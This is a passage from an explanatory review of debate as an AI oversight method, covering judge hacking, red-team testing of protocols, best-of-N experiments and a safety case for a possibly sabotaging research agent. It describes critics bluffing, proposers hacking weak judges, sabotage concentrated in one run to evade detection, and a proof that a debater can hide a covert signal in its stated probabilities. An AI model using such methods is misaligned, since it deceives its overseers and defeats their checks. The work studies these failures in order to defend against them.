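Wells and colleagues suggest fining the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose, as before, that an invented flaw raises the critic's expected reward by 0.25, and that the proposer can expose it half the time. A fine above 0.5 then makes inventing flaws unprofitable. But the proposer will also try to discredit real criticism. If pointing out a real flaw raises the critic's expected reward by 0.40, and the proposer gets it dismissed as spurious one time in five, a fine above 2 would make an honest critic keep quiet. A fine between 0.5 and 2 therefore deters invented flaws without deterring real criticism.

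With a weaker judge, there may be no such range. If the judge recognises only one spurious critique in five and dismisses two real ones in five, the fine would have to be above 1.25 to deter invented critiques and below 1 to preserve honest criticism. The fine relies on the judge to identify the same spurious critiques that the judge tends to fall for, so it becomes less reliable as the judge gets weaker and the need for it grows.

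The fine would be easier to set if something other than the judge could check the accusation. *RLAC* (2025) describes a related method for open-ended writing and similar tasks. A critic names the failures it considers most likely, such as a factual error or an unhandled case in a program, and a separate step verifies them. A critic gains little from inventing a bug if someone then runs the program. It is much harder to check an accusation that an argument is incomplete or unconvincing.

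Wells and colleagues also suggest that both sides submit their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its last attack to the proposer's last defence. But it could still save a false accusation for its final statement, leaving the proposer no chance to answer. The critic would also keep the advantage of having read the solution before criticising it. Giving the proposer the last word would let it answer a late accusation, but in Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weakened judge, the proposer used its rebuttal for aggressive persuasion too.

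No one has published a training run that uses either of these repairs, and Wells and colleagues are unsure whether they would produce a robust protocol or only replace one exploit with a subtler one.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because developers will use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case for a client whether or not the client is guilty. The critic's job is to put as much pressure as possible on the solution. Even if it lies to do this, they would still say the debate is working correctly, as long as the first answer is correct and well-intentioned. The results of Wells and colleagues support part of this view, since proposals improved while the critic made spurious attacks.

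The analogy is imperfect, however, because a court expects its judge to withstand a skilled attorney, and the judges in both experiments often couldn't. If lies persuade the judge as easily as real flaws do, the critic has less reason to search for real flaws, and the proposer has less reason to avoid them. Wells and colleagues allow that a dishonest critic may be acceptable if only the proposals matter, but they say the judge hacking may be their most important observation.

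Another objection is that a model rewarded for cheating in one setting may become more willing to cheat in others, which is one of Kenton and colleagues' own reasons for wanting accurate rewards. In their experiment, the critic and the proposer were the same model, so every reward for a successful bluff also trained the model that developers would go on to use. The bluffing might stay confined to the critic's role, since the instructions differ, but they measured only whether the final answers were correct, not whether the model became less honest elsewhere. Training two separate models would remove this risk but require twice the memory.

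The critic's honesty also matters if developers keep using debate after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run a full debate on a deployed model's work to catch bad behaviour. Whoever reads the debate needs to know when an accusation is serious, and can't work that out if the critic has learned to object to almost everything.

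## How can a protocol be tested against a determined opponent?

Training runs find exploits nobody planned, but they are slow and expensive, and when a run finds none, the search may have been too weak. Designers can learn a lot at lower cost by attacking a protocol themselves before training with it.

### Giving the dishonest side the advantage

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI let the dishonest debater decide whatever their rules left open, such as which disputed objection a debate should pursue. Suppose four objections are in dispute, and the honest debater would win on three of them. If the choice were random, the honest debater would win 75% of the time and the protocol would look promising. A dishonest debater who gets to choose will pick the fourth objection and always win, which shows the designers that the protocol has a weakness. A better way of choosing might fix that weakness,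 so the loss doesn't rule out the whole protocol.

Barnes and colleagues made an exception for the human version of cross-examination, which relied on debaters to act in good faith. They thought this was acceptable where a rule only stood in for something that AI systems could do.

Designers are also poor judges of their own rules, so in August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders to play the dishonest side. She wanted people who knew physics, were very good at argument and deception, and would be ruthless in the debates but cooperative in working out the experiment's rules. She planned to start with a few people because she expected them to find loopholes in those rules first. If they couldn't break the protocol, the team would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. She also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five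 hours a week over two months, since the team would learn little about the protocol if honest debaters lost for lack of practice.

The team's target of 90% accuracy suits this kind of testing. Showing that a protocol raises accuracy from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 debates with the protocol and 1,500 without it. If every verdict is correct, 29 debates are enough to show that accuracy is above 90%, at the usual 5% significance level. A protocol that is right only 65% of the time has about a 1% chance of producing correct verdicts in even ten debates in a row.

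Barnes defended this standard again in 2025, in a discussion with researchers working on prover-estimator debate. She favoured testing whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. Experiments that look for a significant gain over a baseline need so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow. One researcher agreed that the high standard had set her experiments apart from some later ones. A colleague of his, Jacob Pfau, put more weight on cost. Pfau expected models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to vaguer ones, so he saw the practical question as how much it would cost to make that transfer more reliable through debate.

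Pfau also suggested testing protocols with questions about whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use.

Good test questions are hard to find. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, most tests use *sandwiching*, in which a non-expert supervises an AI system with the help of a protocol, and experimenters check whether the result matches what an expert would achieve. Sandwiching requires trustworthy expert answers, but Elasky and colleagues found that the labels in several public datasets were often wrong, and they abandoned three of them. Their models could already solve most of the questions in several other datasets. Wrong labels are especially harmful when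 a test demands high accuracy, because a perfect judge will score only 90% if 10% of the labels are wrong.

Even with good questions, 29 wins against people who never thought of obfuscated arguments would say nothing about obfuscated arguments.

### Picking the best of many answers

*Best-of-N selection* imitates one effect of training without changing the model. Researchers sample *N* answers to a question and keep the one the judge scores highest. If the judge has a weakness, answers that exploit it will tend to be selected.

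In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment applied this to both sides of a debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then judged each exchange by estimating the probability that the solution was correct. This took about 52,500 texts per question and cost around $500.

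The researchers could then vary the pressure on each side without generating anything new. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (50) by the judge's score, the chance that the solution with rank *r* is the best of *n* random draws is

(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ

In a single draw, each solution has a 2% chance of coming up. The judge's favourite has an 18% chance of coming up at least once in ten draws, and a 33% chance in twenty.

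In a debate, the calculation first gives the most weight to the critiques that lower the judge's score most for each solution, which gives the solution a value. It then gives the most weight to the solutions with the highest values, and the researchers check how often those solutions are correct. The table shows an invented example with two solutions and three critiques of each.

| Solution | Score with no critic | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
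|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the wrong solution wins. With a typical critic, the correct one wins narrowly, and with the harshest critic it wins easily.

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They chose questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

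On the programming problems, stronger selection without a critic made the judge accept more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge isn't always easy to exploit. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on the programming problems and the theorems. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the theorems. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers gave the proposer as much room to think as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but not on the theorems.

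Selecting the harshest critiques made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three sets. A follow-up analysis found that averaging over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one added little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. Picking the most damaging critique can add little when the average critique is already enough to put the correct solution first, as in the invented example.

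This is weak evidence that critics don't need to be strong. The estimates get noisier as selection becomes stronger, so the method could have missed a small benefit. Stronger critics also did help on five of the ten programming problems, because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed.

One published transcript suggests that the judge did not check these inputs carefully. The wrong program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique put the true answer for a centre with two neighbours at 6 and noted that the formula also gave 6. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. When a stronger critique put the true answer for the same network at 4, the judge gave the program a 0% chance. The true answer is 5: one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three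 more to reach the second. The formula's answer is therefore wrong and the judge was right to reject the program, but it was persuaded by a wrong calculation. A critic could probably have used an equally confident wrong number against a correct program.

The judge in the main experiments had to answer with a single word, but letting it reason first changed little. Sonnet wrote its critiques without private reasoning, so they sometimes raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The general pattern held on another 30 randomly chosen questions.

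Best-of-N selection is also likely to miss rare exploits. If one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that fools the judge, a pool of 50 answers has a 5% chance of including it. Training can make such a phrase common within a few dozen rounds. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. The test is useful mainly for rejecting bad protocols early.

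### Which number to watch

Developers ultimately care about the accuracy of the answer they will use. Arcadia Alignment measured this instead of the judge's accuracy, because a judge can improve a proposer just by favouring correct answers on average. But developers can detect a failing judge from this measure only after the damage has started. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the final answer's accuracy kept rising while the judge's verdicts got worse.

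The next table repeats the four invented situations used earlier to explain that result. In each, 90% of solutions are correct. The table adds the correlation between verdicts and truth (the Matthews coefficient) and two versions of the agent score difference, which measures whether an expert gains by telling the truth. For simplicity, the calculations use the judge's acceptance rates as probabilities.

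| Situation | Verdicts that are right | Correlation | Score difference, logarithmic | Score difference, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| The critic attacks everything | 55% | 0.27 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| The proposer has hacked the judge | 90% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| The critic has hacked the judge completely | 14% | 0.06 | 1.61 | 0.08 |

The share of correct verdicts hardly changes when the proposer hacks the judge. The correlation falls in all three bad situations, but it doesn't measure how much incentive the proposer still has to be right.

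The two score differences disagree when the critic is too harsh. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define the measure with logarithms but recommend the quadratic score in practice, to avoid infinite values. The quadratic version works out to

2 × (*p*_T − *p*_F)

where *p*_T and *p*_F are the probabilities the judge gives the true and the false answer when an expert argues for each. The logarithmic version depends on the ratio between them. When the critic has hacked the judge completely, a correct solution is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the logarithmic version looks healthy. But a proposer that earns one point per acceptance gains only 0.04 points by being correct. Researchers should therefore calculate the difference from the reward that the expert will actually receive in training.

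In the trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the quadratic difference was about 1.4 for debate, 1.2 for a judge who heard no expert, and between 0.28 and 0.37 for consultancy. This means the probability the judge gave to an expert's answer was about 0.7 higher when the expert argued for the truth in a debate, but less than 0.2 higher in a consultancy. The researchers told the models which side to defend, so the results depend on how well current models imitate a liar.

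An average can also hide the questions that a determined opponent would look for. If the difference is +0.8 on 99 questions and −0.8 on one, the average is still 0.78. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases in future work, since a single piece of vulnerable code might let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control.

Before anyone uses debate to produce rewards on a new kind of task, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic recognises right answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. They found both conditions in their successful pairings.

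### What a safety case would have to show

In a *safety case*, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

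1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, so neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

A theorem about a protocol mainly supports the claim about wrong answers. The claim about equilibrium also requires both sides to be really trying to win. If either side holds back, a wrong answer can survive a debate because nobody seriously tested it. One of UK AISI's suggestions is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, they would take this as evidence that training had not left better strategies unexplored. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this kind.

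UK AISI compares a debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and has a judge rule on each path. To support even the claim about wrong answers, developers would have to show both that the debate reaches nearly the same result as this procedure and that the procedure would find the truth. The procedure might fail if a debater can exploit a claim with two meanings. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate, which UK AISI chose for the sketch, does not. UK AISI hopes a later protocol will combine the two.

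To keep the error rate low once the agent is in use, the developers would continue to debate its actions and train it on the results. They would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. For the claim about harm, UK AISI assume that every remaining error is as damaging as possible, then ask how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But an agent could have the same average error rate by taking 200 bad actions in one run out of 20 and none in the others. Sabotage would then succeed in 5% of runs. Continued training would limit this only if the debates caught some of the bad actions. The errors that matter most are those the judge can't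 see, and the agent may be able to concentrate them in one run.

UK AISI conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they limit it to uses where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. More generally, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify a system after developing it, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. UK AISI's plan to keep training the agent in use answers only part of this criticism.

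### Honest play with a hidden aim

A debate can pass all these tests and still let an expert pursue an aim of its own. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, when it is in fact unsafe and an honest expert could show this in many ways. An expert who also wants to suggest that the owners neglected maintenance can choose the evidence that points that way. Every statement is true and the verdict is right, but the judge also concludes that the owners were negligent, which nobody examined.

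In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater states the probability of each step of a long computation. Reasonable estimates differ slightly, so the opponent must tolerate small gaps. In the most stable case, an honest opponent objects only when its own estimate differs from the debater's by at least 0.33 percentage points. Holland and colleagues proved that a debater can shift every figure by up to about 0.04 points with almost no effect on its chance of winning. The debater can therefore send a signal by choosing whether to shift all the figures up or down.

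At a step where the honest figure is 50%, the debater would say 50.04% or 49.96%, depending on the signal. The protocol uses these figures to draw each step's result, so the signal slightly shifts the results. After a million such steps, someone who knew what to look for could guess the signal correctly about 80% of the time, and after six million about 98% of the time.

Holland and colleagues suggest also letting the opponent object to the average error over many recent steps. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 0.04 points. With this check, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater who keeps shifting its figures this way wins less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to do more work, and the check only catches shifts in a consistent direction. A debater could raise the odd-numbered figures and lower the even-numbered ones,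 so that the errors cancel in the average but remain readable to anyone who knows the pattern.

The result is a proof about one protocol, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether trained models would do this. A leaked fact may also be harmless. But none of the measures of accuracy, correlation or incentive would reveal the leak, because the verdicts are right and debaters are still rewarded for telling the truth. Holland and colleagues mention other possible remedies, such as restricting who can read the transcript or making the stated figures less precise. Reducing precision would be difficult in this protocol because the judge rejects figures that are off by about 0.17 points, so rounding to whole percentages would often make an honest debater lose.
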